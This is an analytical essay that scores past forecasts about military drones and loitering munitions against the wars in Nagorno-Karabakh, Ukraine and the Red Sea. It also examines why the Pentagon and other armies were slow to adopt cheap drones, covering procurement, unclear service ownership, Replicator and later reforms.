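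Drones are probably not the only reason the ratio rose. Ukrainian troops had also learned to deal with the Russian tactic of slipping small groups between their positions. With so few Ukrainians in the front line, Russia had fewer people to hit, which would raise the ratio even if drones had become no more effective. But the thin line could hold only because drones covered the gaps, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

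The war in Ukraine does not test Bronk's argument about the Pacific. He does see a large role for drones in defending Taiwan, which he writes could greatly benefit from hundreds of thousands or even millions of small drones to repel a Chinese landing on its beaches.

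## Which forecasts were wrong, and how?

Analysts did foresee the loitering munition. In the 1990s the Army officer Robert Scales and the defence analysts Michael O'Hanlon and Michael Vickers all forecast that, by about 2020, swarms of loitering munitions would be able to destroy numerous ground targets. Their forecast is one of 81 that Kott and Perconti (2018) set out to score in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*.

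Kott, then chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, and Perconti, then its director, took the forecasts from five sources, which ranged from an Army project on future warfare to a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored how far each forecast had come true, from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors, networks and jamming, averaged 0.87, while those about physical technologies, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

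### What counted as a success

A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had built the system and qualified it through tests, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti did not require combat use. They reasoned that wars depend on politics, so a forecast should not be marked wrong just because nobody had needed the technology yet. The rule makes sense for a laboratory that has to decide which research to fund.

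Loitering munitions easily pass this test, because the Harop had been on the market for about a decade. Swarms are harder to judge. If the word means many munitions launched together, the Chinese truck with 18 Harpys might be enough. If it means munitions that coordinate with each other, the scientists would have needed evidence of successful trials.

Kott and Perconti did not publish a score for the swarm forecast. They put it in a group of 12 about weapons that hit targets out of the shooter's sight, and the group averaged 0.75. Most forecasts scored either 0 or 1, so that average could come from nine successes and three failures, and the swarm forecast could have been either.

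Even a perfect score would show only that a capability existed, not how many armies would buy the weapon, what it would cost, whether it would survive jamming or how it would affect a war. The scientists did their scoring before the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh, but under this rule the war could hardly have changed the result for a munition already on sale.

A stricter scoring rule can produce a much lower success rate. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study that counted a technology forecast as successful only if the predicted event happened close to the predicted date. Only 14 percent of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Kott and Perconti removed the caveats from the forecasts they assessed, so "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available by 2020". Cautious forecasts were therefore scored the same way as confident ones.

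A larger gap in the study is that it scored the technologies forecasters had predicted but did not look for important ones that nobody had predicted. A forecaster who predicted one obvious weapon and missed ten others would get a perfect score. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this gap, call such omissions as serious as false predictions, and recommend studying them.

One forecast on their list was that an infantry soldier would be able to carry a miniature precision weapon that could destroy a tank, which sounds a little like an FPV drone. But none of the 81 forecasts covers price or civilian parts, which made FPV drones so common in Ukraine.

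### Ten claims at four dates

Judging forecasts of adoption and effect requires evidence from wars, and the verdict can depend on the date of the judgment. The table uses four dates. The first is late 2020, when Azerbaijan had just won in Nagorno-Karabakh. The second is mid-2022, when Russia had learned to shoot down Ukraine's TB2s but neither Shaheds nor FPV drones had yet appeared in large numbers. The third is 2024, by which time Ukraine was making FPV drones by the million. The last is December 2026.

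"Mixed" means that the evidence points both ways, and "open" means that no war had yet tested the claim.

| Forecaster | Claim | Kind | Late 2020 | Mid-2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scales, O'Hanlon and Vickers, 1990s | Swarms of loitering munitions will be able to destroy many ground targets | Capability | Mostly right | Mostly right | Mostly right | Mostly right |
| Gilli and Gilli, 2016 | Drone strikes will not spread to many countries | Adoption | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
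| CNAS, 2017 | More states will use drones to strike abroad | Adoption | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Horowitz and colleagues, 2016 | Armed groups will find small explosive drones useful | Adoption | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Hammes, 2014 | Within the decade, US forces should expect cheap drone attacks on every combat deployment | Adoption | Mixed | Mixed | Mostly right | Mostly right |
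| Horowitz and colleagues, 2016 | Current drones will not decide wars between states | Effect | Mixed | Right | Right | Right |
| Kreps, 2018 | Current drones will matter little in civil wars | Effect | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Gilli and Gilli, 2016 | Drones with short endurance and weak sensors matter little to international stability | Effect | Open | Open | Mixed | Wrong |
| Hammes, 2016 | Cheap drones may favour the defender | Effect | Mixed | Mixed | Right on land | Right on land |
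| Hammes, 2016 | Small states and groups will gain capabilities once reserved for major powers | Effect | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |

By late 2020 it was mostly clear which forecasts of adoption had been right, and those judgments have not reversed since. The forecast that drone strikes would stay rare, for example, had already failed once Turkey and the United Arab Emirates flew them in Libya. Judgments about forecasts of effectiveness changed much more, because they depended on how well the enemy had adapted.

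The sceptics' main claim, that air defences would keep drones from deciding wars between states, looked weakest in late 2020 and strongest in mid-2022. Fried reports in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* that the TB2 and similar drones now mostly fly surveillance missions over the Black Sea because they are so vulnerable. But small drones and one-way drones became much more important after mid-2022. An analyst who stopped scoring forecasts that summer could have concluded that the sceptics had been right about drones in general.

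Hammes's claim that drones would favour defence looked doubtful in 2020, when they helped Azerbaijan attack. He had compared their effect to that of firepower between 1863 and 1917, which led to trench warfare. His claim looked stronger by 2024, when drones were making it deadly for either army in Ukraine to gather troops or move near the front.

In 2024, analysts were still cautious about the overall effect of drones. CEPA (2024), a think tank that works on European security, described them as "enablers and force multipliers" that helped Ukrainian forces find and hit targets faster. That description fits an army that uses drones mainly to help other weapons, but it fits less well in 2026, when drones cause most Russian casualties by every published estimate.

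### Errors that stand

The clearest errors were about which countries would use drones. In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, Gilli and Gilli concluded that drone strikes "would still not proliferate" because the supporting infrastructure was so complex and expensive. In a 2016 essay for The Diplomat, *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown*, they cited Turkey's failure to build its own Predator as evidence that other countries were not catching up, but by 2020 Turkish drones had helped to win two wars.

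The Gillis may have had their facts about Turkey right when they wrote, but they were wrong to treat the Predator as the standard a country had to reach. The TB2 only had to be good enough to destroy the tanks and launchers of armies with poor air defences.

Michael Kreuzer, who wrote a 2014 dissertation on the spread of drones, made a similar mistake and later admitted it. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare – A Ten Year Review*, he judged two of his main predictions largely correct, that advanced long-range drones would spread to few countries and that many armies would adopt tactical ones. But he had not foreseen how counter-drone technology would spread or that major exporters would emerge besides the United States, China and Israel. Because he was judging his own predictions, the errors he admits are better evidence than the successes he claims.

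Kreps made a less noticed error in slides for a 2018 talk, where she rated the consequences of existing drones as high for counterterrorism and domestic repression, moderate for armed groups, and low for interstate and civil wars. Libya contradicted the civil war rating within two years, when drones helped end the siege of Tripoli. According to the headline of a December 2021 New York Times report that Calcara and colleagues cite, foreign drones also tipped the balance in Ethiopia's civil war. Both cases involved foreign suppliers, so they do not show that a government or a rebel army could have done the same without them.

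The Gillis also wrote that the spread of aircraft with "very limited endurance, sensors, and computing power" mattered little for international stability. Cheap FPV drones have exactly these limitations, yet by 2026 they had done much to stall a nuclear power's advance in the largest war in Europe since 1945. It is hard to argue that their spread mattered little for stability.

The Gillis were right that simple countermeasures could stop most such drones, but they did not consider that an army might accept the losses.

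They also thought that mortars and car bombs were much more cost-effective for terrorists than drones, and early evidence supported them. Hammes (2020), in *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap*, counts more than 80 Islamic State drone attacks between October 2016 and January 2017. Together, those attacks killed about a dozen people, fewer than a single car bomb can kill.

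The claim no longer holds for the best-equipped groups. In *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, a podcast from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz says the Houthis spent almost two years firing weapons worth $20,000 to $50,000 each at ships in the Red Sea. The US Navy used $2 million missiles to stop them. At those prices, each missile cost at least 40 times as much as the weapon it was meant to stop.

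### Claims about other weapons

Some of the sceptics' claims look wrong only when applied to drones they did not cover. A 2016 review on Lawfare explained that the infrastructure argument concerned systems "beyond those that more closely resemble an Amazon.com hobbyist toy". The 2022 study by Calcara and colleagues covered only large reusable drones. Horowitz and colleagues limited their 2016 forecast to "current-generation" drones, and the TB2's decline in Ukraine supports that forecast.

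But readers did not always see these limits. The abstract of the article by Horowitz and colleagues refers to current-generation drones, while the journal's summary omits that qualifier and says that drones "will not play a decisive role in interstate conflicts". A general who read only the summary would have taken it as a forecast about all drones.

The Gillis cannot use the same defence, because loitering munitions were one of the three kinds of drone on which they tested their theory. Their conclusion that only the richest countries could field combat-effective drones therefore covered the weapon that Azerbaijan used effectively against Armenian air defences. Their forecast was about fielding drones as well as building them, so it applies even though Azerbaijan bought its loitering munitions from Israel instead of designing them.

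None of the narrower claims is false, but together they leave out the weapons that mattered most. A forecast about Reapers can be correct and still mislead an army that is deciding what to buy, if its soldiers will mostly face other weapons.

### Claims too vague to score

Kott and Perconti discarded forecasts that were too vague to judge, such as a "growing role of information". By that standard, they would have discarded many claims from the drone debate. The Gillis wrote that poor countries' drones would not change "the distribution of military power in the international system", but they did not say how large a change would count. Azerbaijan's victory changed the military balance in the South Caucasus but not between the United States and China, so both the Gillis and their critics can cite it as support.

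Forecasts with vague dates are as hard to check as forecasts with vague effects. Andrea and Mauro Gilli said in May 2016 that drone wars between states were not viable "at present or on the near future". Horowitz and colleagues expected drones to have their real impact in the "mid- to long-term".

Kott and Perconti call a forecast short-term if it looks one to five years ahead, mid-term at six to ten years and long-term at 11 to 30. By that standard, the Gillis' near future ran until 2021, so it included the war in Nagorno-Karabakh. Their forecast was wrong, although Azerbaijan also needed artillery and infantry to win.

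The same definitions make the forecast by Horowitz and colleagues look better. Cheap one-way drones became important in Ukraine at the very start of its window, which ran from late 2022 to 2046, but a forecast with such a long window is hard to get wrong.

Words such as "unlikely" also make forecasts hard to judge. An analyst who calls an outcome unlikely is not proved wrong if it happens once. None of these authors gave a probability, so it would take many forecasts by the same person to tell bad judgement from bad luck.

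### Where the enthusiasts went wrong

Some enthusiasts made errors at least as large. Calcara and colleagues collected several of their claims, including the geographer Ian Shaw's 2013 statement that "fleets of weaponised drones" were eclipsing large-scale ground wars. Nine years later, Russia and Ukraine began the largest ground war in Europe since 1945. Drones became central to the war but did not replace soldiers.

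Other enthusiasts said that drones would give attackers the advantage by slipping through air defences. Hammes expected them to favour defenders, and the land war in Ukraine has so far been closer to that forecast.

Hammes's own weakest claim was that cheap weapons would narrow the gap between strong and weak states. *The Melians' Revenge* (Hammes, 2019) takes its title from Thucydides' account of how Athens crushed the small island of Melos. Hammes argued that new technology might let small states escape that fate. He proposed that NATO's eastern members defend themselves with cheap autonomous drones, missiles and improvised explosives. He wrote that a battery of ten trucks could launch thousands of drones over a battlefield, and that "with focused effort, this is achievable today".

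Ukraine's experience makes that plan look optimistic about timing. Hammes assumed an attack with very little warning, to which NATO would have to respond within hours or days. In Ukraine, drones came to dominate the front only in the third year of the war. No war has tested the plan directly, because Russia has not invaded a NATO member and in February 2022 Ukraine did not have the kind of force the plan called for.

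The general claim that cheap drones narrow the gap between weak and strong forces has a mixed record, because strong forces can buy them too. Azerbaijan was richer than Armenia and used drones to widen its advantage. Russia adopted Shaheds and FPVs soon after they proved useful. CNAS found that Ukraine had tried to match the quantity and quality of Russia's military drones but could not fully close the gap, because those drones needed specialised military technology. The Gillis had made a similar argument in 2016.

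The claim has been more accurate at sea. Russia destroyed Ukraine's fleet in 2022, yet Fried reports that Ukraine used low-cost naval drones to push the Russian navy out of the western Black Sea. Russia lost about 20 vessels. Hammes had written in 2016 that cheap underwater drones might substitute for a submarine force, so he anticipated this kind of contest.

The Houthis also gained an ability to threaten shipping that few navies once had. But Hammes had predicted that even insurgent groups would be able to strike at intercontinental range, and the Houthi campaign was regional. Cheap drones have let weaker forces do serious harm to stronger ones, but they have not made the two sides equal.

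Hammes was also too confident when he wrote in 2020 that sheer numbers of drones would "overwhelm any current antiair system". Ukraine's defences have stopped most Shaheds in nearly every period on record, although enough get through to do serious damage. He might object that he meant autonomous swarms, which Russia has not launched on that scale.

He also expected autonomy to defeat jamming. Ukrainian and Russian drone makers first got around jamming with fibre-optic cable, which keeps the human pilot in control.

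His estimates of production were closer. He imagined a factory with 100 printers making 10,000 drones a day. The Ukrainian firm that Davis cites makes about 1,000 a day, and Ukraine's whole output of FPVs in 2025 averaged roughly 8,000 a day, nearly what Hammes expected from one small factory. Ukraine's output was still far more than armies were buying when he wrote. In 2019 his example of a country acquiring "large numbers" was Poland, which planned to buy 1,000 drones a year at about $7,000 each.

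### How the authors revised their views

Horowitz has changed his emphasis more than any other leading sceptic. In 2016 he and his co-authors wrote that current drones were "simply not game changing". In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, he says that Ukraine, the Red Sea and the fighting between Israel and Iran prove that "a change in the character of warfare has occurred". He calls this an era of "precise mass", in which almost any country, and some militant groups, can launch large numbers of precise strikes.

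The 2016 forecast was about drones like the Reaper, while precise mass is mostly about cheap one-way weapons, so this is partly a change of subject. Horowitz and colleagues had also considered cheap, disposable swarms. Popular Science's *How The Next Generation Of Drones Could Reshape Future War*, a 2016 report on their working paper, described how an attacker with no pilots to protect could use such swarms to overwhelm air defences.

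In 2016 Horowitz and two co-authors named swarming, stealth and speed as the developments that could make drones matter between states. He now credits artificial intelligence and autonomy, the spread of precision guidance, and commercial manufacturing. He points out that precision guidance is about 50 years old and that Ukraine's weapons do not need the latest AI models.

The biggest addition is the fall in price. Davis calculates that a GPS receiver now costs 0.13 percent of what it did in 1980. Much of that fall came before 2016, so the sceptics could have seen it, as Hammes did.

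Horowitz says that not everything has changed, and he avoids the word "revolutionary" because he thinks a similar debate in the 1990s got lost in arguments over the word's definition. But in *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There* (2026), he argued that the war with Iran was already exposing the limits of the US Navy's expensive ships and that the Navy had to change what it builds.

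Davis accepts the idea of precise mass but thinks Horowitz left out its most important consequence, that soldiers can no longer gather safely.

Kreps also seems to have changed her view. In 2016 she and her co-authors wrote that air defences were lethal to drones because the drones flew low and slow. Calcara and colleagues cite a 2021 chapter by Kreps and Sarah Maxey among works arguing that drones are hard for air defences to detect because they are small and fly low and slow. Both claims can be true, for different drones and radars, but they support opposite forecasts.

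Hammes became more certain over time. In 2016 he wrote that small, smart and cheap weapons "may be able to dominate combat", and by 2020 that they "will fundamentally change the character of war". In the Stimson Center's *We Can't Buy Our Way Out*, he says that the new conditions make current American forces increasingly vulnerable and adds, "This is not a theory or a prediction." He cites Horowitz for the point, so Hammes, an enthusiast, and Horowitz, a former sceptic, now largely agree about what has happened.

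The think tank CNAS concentrated on reusable drones in its 2017 recommendations. Its *Countering the Swarm* (2025) says that cheap drones have "democratized mass precision fires" and will probably threaten American forces in any future conflict. A Hoover Institution essay takes a similar view of Ukraine but adds that low cost is not enough, because an army also has to deliver, replace and adapt its weapons quickly.

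The Gillis revised their position least. In 2022, writing with Calcara and others, they still argued that drones need expensive support and skilled people and so do little for weak states, but they no longer presented this as a reason few countries would use drones in war. They also wrote that a regional or great power could restore the balance in a war with many drones by giving its local ally air defences, electronic warfare equipment and trained personnel. This weakens their 2016 argument, since a state that cannot build the necessary support may be able to get it from an ally.

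## Which institutional causes explain the miss?

Analysts and armies had several chances to correct their expectations before Azerbaijan's victory in 2020. Between 2016 and 2019, small or one-way drones attacked soldiers, an air base and one of the world's most important oil plants. Most explanations for the slow response are institutional. Armies had grown used to safe skies, governments slowly bought small numbers of expensive machines, no service wanted the weapon, and analysts lacked money, data or access. These causes better explain why armies were slow to act than why analysts misjudged the weapon.

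### Four warnings

In April 2016 Armenia and Azerbaijan fought for four days over Nagorno-Karabakh, and Azerbaijan reportedly became the first country to use the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, in combat. *Game of drones in the South Caucasus* (Abbasova 2020), a report for the Topchubashov Center in Baku, calls this war a turning point. Azerbaijan expanded its own drone production, and in early 2019 it agreed to buy two more Israeli types of loitering munition. American sceptics paid less attention. Horowitz and colleagues did not mention the Harop in the essay they published in December 2016.

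The Islamic State's drones worried the US Army more, because they flew over American troops. Guelfi, Jayamaha and Robison (2020), in *The Imperative for the U.S. Military to Develop a Counter-UAS Strategy*, wrote that US forces in Syria could not keep control of the air below 3,500 feet for long. In Mosul, armed drones slowed the Iraqi army's advance. In 2017 General David Perkins, who ran the US Army's training and doctrine command, warned that an enemy could use up the Army's Patriot missiles, which cost about $3 million each, by buying $300 quadcopters on eBay.

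The US Army did change its plans. It had been about to scrap its Avengers, vehicles that fire short-range Stinger missiles, but began to overhaul them instead. It also assigned Stinger teams to combat units. Guelfi and colleagues thought this was too little. The Army had tried Stinger teams in the 1990s, and a senior official recalled that at least 80 percent of their shots, evidently in exercises, came after the enemy had destroyed most of the formation.

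In January 2018, 13 home-made drones carrying small bombs attacked Russia's air base at Khmeimim in Syria and its naval facility at Tartus. Guelfi and colleagues write that the raid caused casualties and damage, but the Russian defence ministry said at the time that its crews had stopped all 13. If the ministry was right, the raid supported the sceptics, since good defences had stopped a few crude drones. Russia seems to have treated the attack as a problem of base defence, not a reason to build such drones in bulk. When it wanted cheap long-range drones in 2022, it got them from Iran.

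In September 2019 drones and cruise missiles hit the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq and briefly halved the kingdom's oil output. Kofman, who attributes the attack to Iran, cites the defence analyst Stephen Bryen's claim that American, French and Swiss air-defence systems protected the Saudi facilities but none detected or engaged the drones. The United States responded by sending more Patriots to Saudi Arabia. The following year, Guelfi and colleagues still described the US Army as relying on ageing air defences against every kind of drone.

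The warnings reached the people in charge, but most of the armed forces concerned repaired or reinforced their existing defences. Only Azerbaijan bought many more of the attacking weapons.

### Two decades of safe skies

According to Guelfi and colleagues, American ground troops had not come under air attack for more than six decades before the Islamic State's drones appeared. During the wars that followed the September 2001 attacks, the US Army kept its long-range air defences and cut most of its short-range ones to save money. Senior leaders called this a calculated risk because they expected the Air Force to defeat any air threat. Soldiers also lost the habits of camouflage and dispersal that protect troops from aircraft.

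Air bases had the same problem. The Mitchell Institute (2026), an American think tank that argues for air power, writes that airmen worked at overseas bases for decades with minimal concern about air threats. During the American war with Iran in March 2026, Iranian missiles and drones destroyed an E-3 radar aircraft at a base in Saudi Arabia, damaged several refuelling aircraft and injured more than ten people.

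CNAS found that the Pentagon had invested in defences against drones for nearly a decade, but with too little money and too little urgency. It also criticised the tests because developers often used unrealistic copies of enemy drones, which made them too confident in their systems. US forces were surprised when militias in Iraq and Syria began frequent drone attacks on American bases in October 2023.

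All this is strong evidence that safe skies left American forces exposed, but it explains the forecasts much less well. Horowitz and colleagues thought drones would matter little between states because air defences would shoot them down. The US Army had been cutting the short-range weapons this argument depended on, so an analyst who took the cuts seriously should have worried more about drones, at least where American troops were the target. Safe skies may have affected analysts less directly. For 15 years the drones in the news were mostly American ones hunting militants, which made it easy to think of a drone as something the stronger side flies.

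### A few expensive machines

Kathleen Hicks, the US deputy secretary of defense from 2021 to 2025, and her speechwriter Aaron Sherman blame the way the Pentagon buys weapons. Their *Move Fast and Scale* (2026) describes a planning and budget cycle that takes two years even when it works, which it often did not. Between 2011 and 2023 the Pentagon spent nearly five years in total under continuing resolutions, stopgap laws that largely freeze spending at the previous year's amounts and purposes. New weapons were hard to fund because they had no funding from the previous year. Many promising designs reached the prototype stage but never mass production.

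Hicks and Sherman also describe resistance inside the services. Robert Gates, defense secretary from 2006 to 2011, wrote that he could not understand why it was so hard to persuade Air Force leaders that the Predator and Reaper belonged in their future. The US Navy spent over a decade on an uncrewed aircraft that could scout and strike from carriers, then turned it into a tanker to refuel crewed jets. Hicks and Sherman concede that the change may have been the wisest course, so the case is a doubtful example of prejudice against drones.

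Faster procedures did not fully solve the problem. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapons programmes in its 2026 assessment. It found that some had entered a fast-track route with immature technology, which then delayed them.

The Pentagon could buy quickly when it had to. After roadside bombs killed many American soldiers in Iraq, Defense Secretary Robert Gates pushed through tens of thousands of MRAP armoured trucks. Casualties in them were about 75 percent lower than in the older Humvees. But the trucks used proven technology, and Gates had almost unlimited money and could justify the purchase with obvious deaths. Before 2022, loitering munitions had not caused similar American losses.

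Hicks and Sherman ran a programme meant to fix these problems, so they have reason to stress how bad the problems were. Slow development also cannot be the whole explanation for loitering munitions, because American special forces already had the Switchblade and the Pentagon could have ordered far more of them.

This cause helps explain one of the analysts' mistakes. The Gillis had reasoned that if rich countries struggled with drones, poorer ones would struggle more. But if budget rules and services protective of their jets caused part of the trouble, a poorer country without those obstacles could move faster. Azerbaijan imported the finished Harop from Israel in 2011, according to Abbasova, so it did not have to develop the weapon itself.

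### A weapon without an owner

A loitering munition flies like an aircraft, explodes like a missile and can be light enough for an infantry soldier to carry, so an air force, an artillery branch and the infantry could each reasonably expect another to pay for it. This ambiguity had already helped end an American programme in the 1970s, when an arms treaty counted an armed drone as a cruise missile.

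The most detailed recent evidence comes from the US Navy. Officials there told GAO (2026) that nobody had formally set out who was responsible for robotic and autonomous systems, and that this caused inefficiency and confusion. GAO also found that the Navy still organised its requirements and budgets largely around ships, submarines and crewed aircraft, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov. Military Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* explains that a drone boat paid for from the budget for ships has to compete with ships the Navy already regards as a priority.

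In August 2026 the U.S. Navy appointed a single manager for these systems. In its announcement, *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026), it admitted that years of fragmented practices had "dispersed accountability" and slowed deliveries. The announcement mainly concerns vessels, so it is indirect evidence about loitering munitions.

The Predator is the best argument against this explanation. The Air Force clearly owned it, yet Gates still had to force the service to buy more. Clear ownership does not help much if the owner would rather spend the money on something else.

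### What analysts could see

There is little public evidence that money influenced the sceptics' forecasts. Companies that sold expensive drones had little reason to welcome papers arguing that such aircraft were easy to shoot down. Think tanks and academics who depend on government grants or contacts might avoid some conclusions, but nobody has shown that this happened here.

Analysts had decent public data on who was buying drones. In March 2015 The Guardian published statistics from SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks the arms trade. Abbasova cites them to show that Azerbaijan was the world's fourth-largest importer of drones between 2010 and 2014, with 7.8 percent of the total. A researcher looking for small countries that took drones seriously could have found Azerbaijan in these figures a year before the Harop attacks.

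Many writers relied on the same few studies. In 2020 Guelfi and colleagues still put the number of countries with armed drones at 16 or more, the Fuhrmann and Horowitz figure that CNAS had used in 2017. They also borrowed Sayler's four classes of drone from 2015 and cited the Gillis on why military drones spread slowly. They were warning about drones, yet much of their evidence came from the sceptics or from people who used the same data.

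Outsiders knew much less about how well the weapons worked. After the fighting in April 2016, Armenia said it had shot down ten Azerbaijani drones but published images of only two, according to Abbasova. Azerbaijan said it had shot down five Armenian drones. Nobody could calculate from such claims how often a Harop hit its target.

Secrecy remains a problem, especially for outside analysts, who have less information than Congress or former officials. The Congressional Research Service briefing *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) notes that some members of the US Congress had trouble getting information about the Pentagon's main drone programme. Hicks launched that programme, but 18 months after leaving office she and Sherman could not say whether it had met its target.

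Better access might have improved the forecasts, but there is little evidence for this. Horowitz later worked in the Pentagon, and Hicks and Sherman say his advice strongly influenced their judgement that enough suitable weapons were nearly ready. By then, however, he had also watched more than a year of war in Ukraine, which analysts without his access could follow too.

### Who bought early, and who did not

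Comparing countries helps test these explanations. Israel, Turkey and Azerbaijan bought or built loitering munitions early, while Armenia was attacked with them and adapted badly.

Israel pursued loitering munitions even though it had controlled the air above its own troops for decades and spent heavily on advanced jets, so those conditions are not enough to make a country neglect such weapons. It had lost many aircraft to Egyptian and Syrian missiles in 1973, which gave it a strong reason to want a weapon that could destroy radars without risking a pilot.

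Israeli companies also relied on foreign customers, so they did not have to wait for their own army to decide. Guelfi and colleagues put Israel's share of international drone transfers at over 60 percent across 30 years. But Israel's head start in attack did not make it equally good at defence. In 2016 its forces fired several missiles at one small drone from Syria, and all of them missed.

Turkey already operated the Harpy, and drones were useful every day in its long-running war with Kurdish militants. It sought foreign drones while developing its own, so it did not depend on one supplier's decision.

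Azerbaijan began acquiring drones well before the 2016 fighting. Abbasova dates its first purchases to about 2008. In 2009 it agreed with Israel to build a drone factory, which started work two years later. After 2016 the factory made a loitering munition under licence and prototypes of three more. Azerbaijan opened a training centre for operators in 2018 and signed a $13 million contract for another batch of Israeli loitering munitions in early 2019. It also bought jammers from Belarus and Turkey to use against Armenian drones. Abbasova's think tank is not neutral, but the dates and contracts support the general picture.

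Armenia did make some preparations. It had built a small reconnaissance drone by 2011 and displayed its own loitering munition, the HREESH, in 2018. It used a $200 million Russian loan to buy shoulder-fired missiles and a system for detecting radio and radar signals. But Kofman thinks the Armenian military failed to adapt "in almost every respect" after 2016. He criticises its purchase of old Osa missile launchers from Jordan when it needed modern air defences and jammers. An Armenian government committee urgently called in local drone companies in July 2020, after new clashes on the border and about ten weeks before the war began.

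Lack of money explains only part of the difference. Armenia's defence budget in 2020 was less than a third of Azerbaijan's, but the $13 million contract would have used only about 2 percent of Armenia's. Finding a seller was probably harder. Azerbaijan was a large customer of Israel's defence companies, and Armenia bought most of its weapons from Russia, which was not yet exporting comparable munitions in large numbers.

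Kofman mostly blames Armenia's leaders, whom he calls "delusional about the military balance". They had won the previous war and acted as if they were still the stronger side. The two countries' aims may also have mattered. Azerbaijan needed a new way to attack because it wanted to retake territory from an army dug into the mountains. Armenia wanted to keep that territory, and its existing forces had been enough to do so for 26 years.

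These four cases do not support a single institutional cause. Armenia had not experienced two decades of safe skies, and the American budget process did not affect its decisions. The early buyers seem to have had both a specific military problem that the weapon could solve and a company nearby or willing to sell it. Four countries chosen after the results were known cannot prove this, and Armenia also had a military problem, though its leaders did not recognise how serious it was.

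### Was the caution reasonable?

In 2016 the combat record of loitering munitions consisted mainly of a few attacks in a four-day war, reported by two governments that had reasons to lie. The Islamic State's drones killed few people. Britain's Fire Shadow programme had produced nothing the country could use.

Buying early also has drawbacks. In 2023 Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman and former Marine, warned the Pentagon not to fund small drones with money for long-range anti-ship missiles, which the United States would need in a war with China. A large stock bought in 2016 would also have become outdated. The Mitchell Institute reports that Ukrainian officials think they need new defences every few weeks, and it quotes the head of Sweden's air force as saying that Ukraine uses almost none of the weapons it received in the way their makers intended.

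American drones were still unimpressive ten years later. At a Pentagon contest at Fort Benning, Georgia, in early 2026, only 24 percent of the drones flew 10 kilometres. At the next contest, later that year, all 11 models tested over long distances reached 15 kilometres (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). The first result supports the people who had been cautious, but the second weakens their case because it suggests that a realistic test with large orders at stake could improve the products within months. The Pentagon could have held such a contest years earlier for much less than the price of a large stockpile.

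Caution about purchases was also no reason to neglect training. Guelfi and colleagues called camouflage, dispersal and hardened positions a cheap and quick answer to drones, and they wanted units to practise against commercial drones at their home bases, much as the US Army had trained soldiers against roadside bombs. These defences would have been worthwhile even if the sceptics had been entirely right, since armies also need them against ordinary aircraft and artillery.

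### What Replicator and its successors delivered

The Pentagon's programmes since 2023 are a useful check on whether the causes persist, because by then the evidence from Ukraine was public and senior officials agreed that the United States needed cheap drones in large numbers.

In August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, which was meant to field thousands of cheap uncrewed aircraft, boats and other systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to deter China. It cost about $1 billion over two years, and its first purchases included the Switchblade 600 loitering munition. Hicks and Sherman say it was on track when they left office in January 2025. But in September 2025 DefenseScoop (2025), citing current and former officials, reported that the military had received only hundreds of systems. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that thousands more were on contract.

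Late budgets were part of the problem. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. Hicks's team had designed Replicator to run on the regular budget and had assumed it would pass on time.

The Pentagon also kept changing who ran Replicator. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to technology companies, ran it first. In 2025 the Pentagon moved it to a new group under Special Operations Command (The Washington Times, 2025). In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department the administration now calls the Department of War, put that group under a new manager for all uncrewed systems. In his memorandum, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth wrote that the United States had been "slow to field these capabilities at scale". He gave the manager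 wide control over budgets and contracts but exempted existing major weapons programmes.

Three months later Hegseth announced a fourth organisation for this work, an Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will have some of the powers of a military service, and that the services will create new career paths for specialists in autonomous systems. These reforms are meant to address the lack of an organisation responsible for the work. They show that Pentagon leaders believe this explanation, but they don't establish that it is correct.

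The table compares the goals with the results published by early December 2026.

| Programme | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator, first phase (2023) | Thousands of cheap uncrewed systems by August 2025 | Hundreds by summer 2025, with thousands more on contract and no public final count |
| Drone Dominance Program (2025) | More than 200,000 small drones by 2027 | About 30,000 ordered after the first contest and about 60,000 more planned after the second |
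| Deliveries to US forces in the Middle East (2026) | No published total | More than 1,300 one-way attack drones, 100 uncrewed vessels and 24,000 counter-drone systems |
| Autonomous Warfare Command (2026) | Ready to begin operations by 1 October 2027 | Mission approved, with the first permanent commander due to be nominated by 7 January 2027 |

The figures for the Middle East come from a Pentagon statement in Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), which gives the cost as about $782 million. The Pentagon has an interest in presenting the numbers favourably, and the statement does not include how many of the systems troops have used.

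Purchases are growing quickly but are still small by the standards of the war in Ukraine. The 1,300 one-way attack drones delivered in 2026 are about half the number Russia launched in one week that May. The first Drone Dominance order, for about 30,000 small drones, is roughly one month's output from the Ukrainian firm that Davis describes. Such orders do not always lead to deliveries, as Replicator showed.

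American troops no longer have safe skies, and in 2026 the Pentagon bought counter-drone equipment much faster than it had in the previous decade. That resembles the MRAP case, in which visible losses sped up a slow system. The purchasing and ownership problems have lasted longer. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon still plans to ask Congress for the new command's powers, and that officials wrote that Hegseth could delegate the authority he already has if Congress does not act. The next defense secretary could then revoke those powers.

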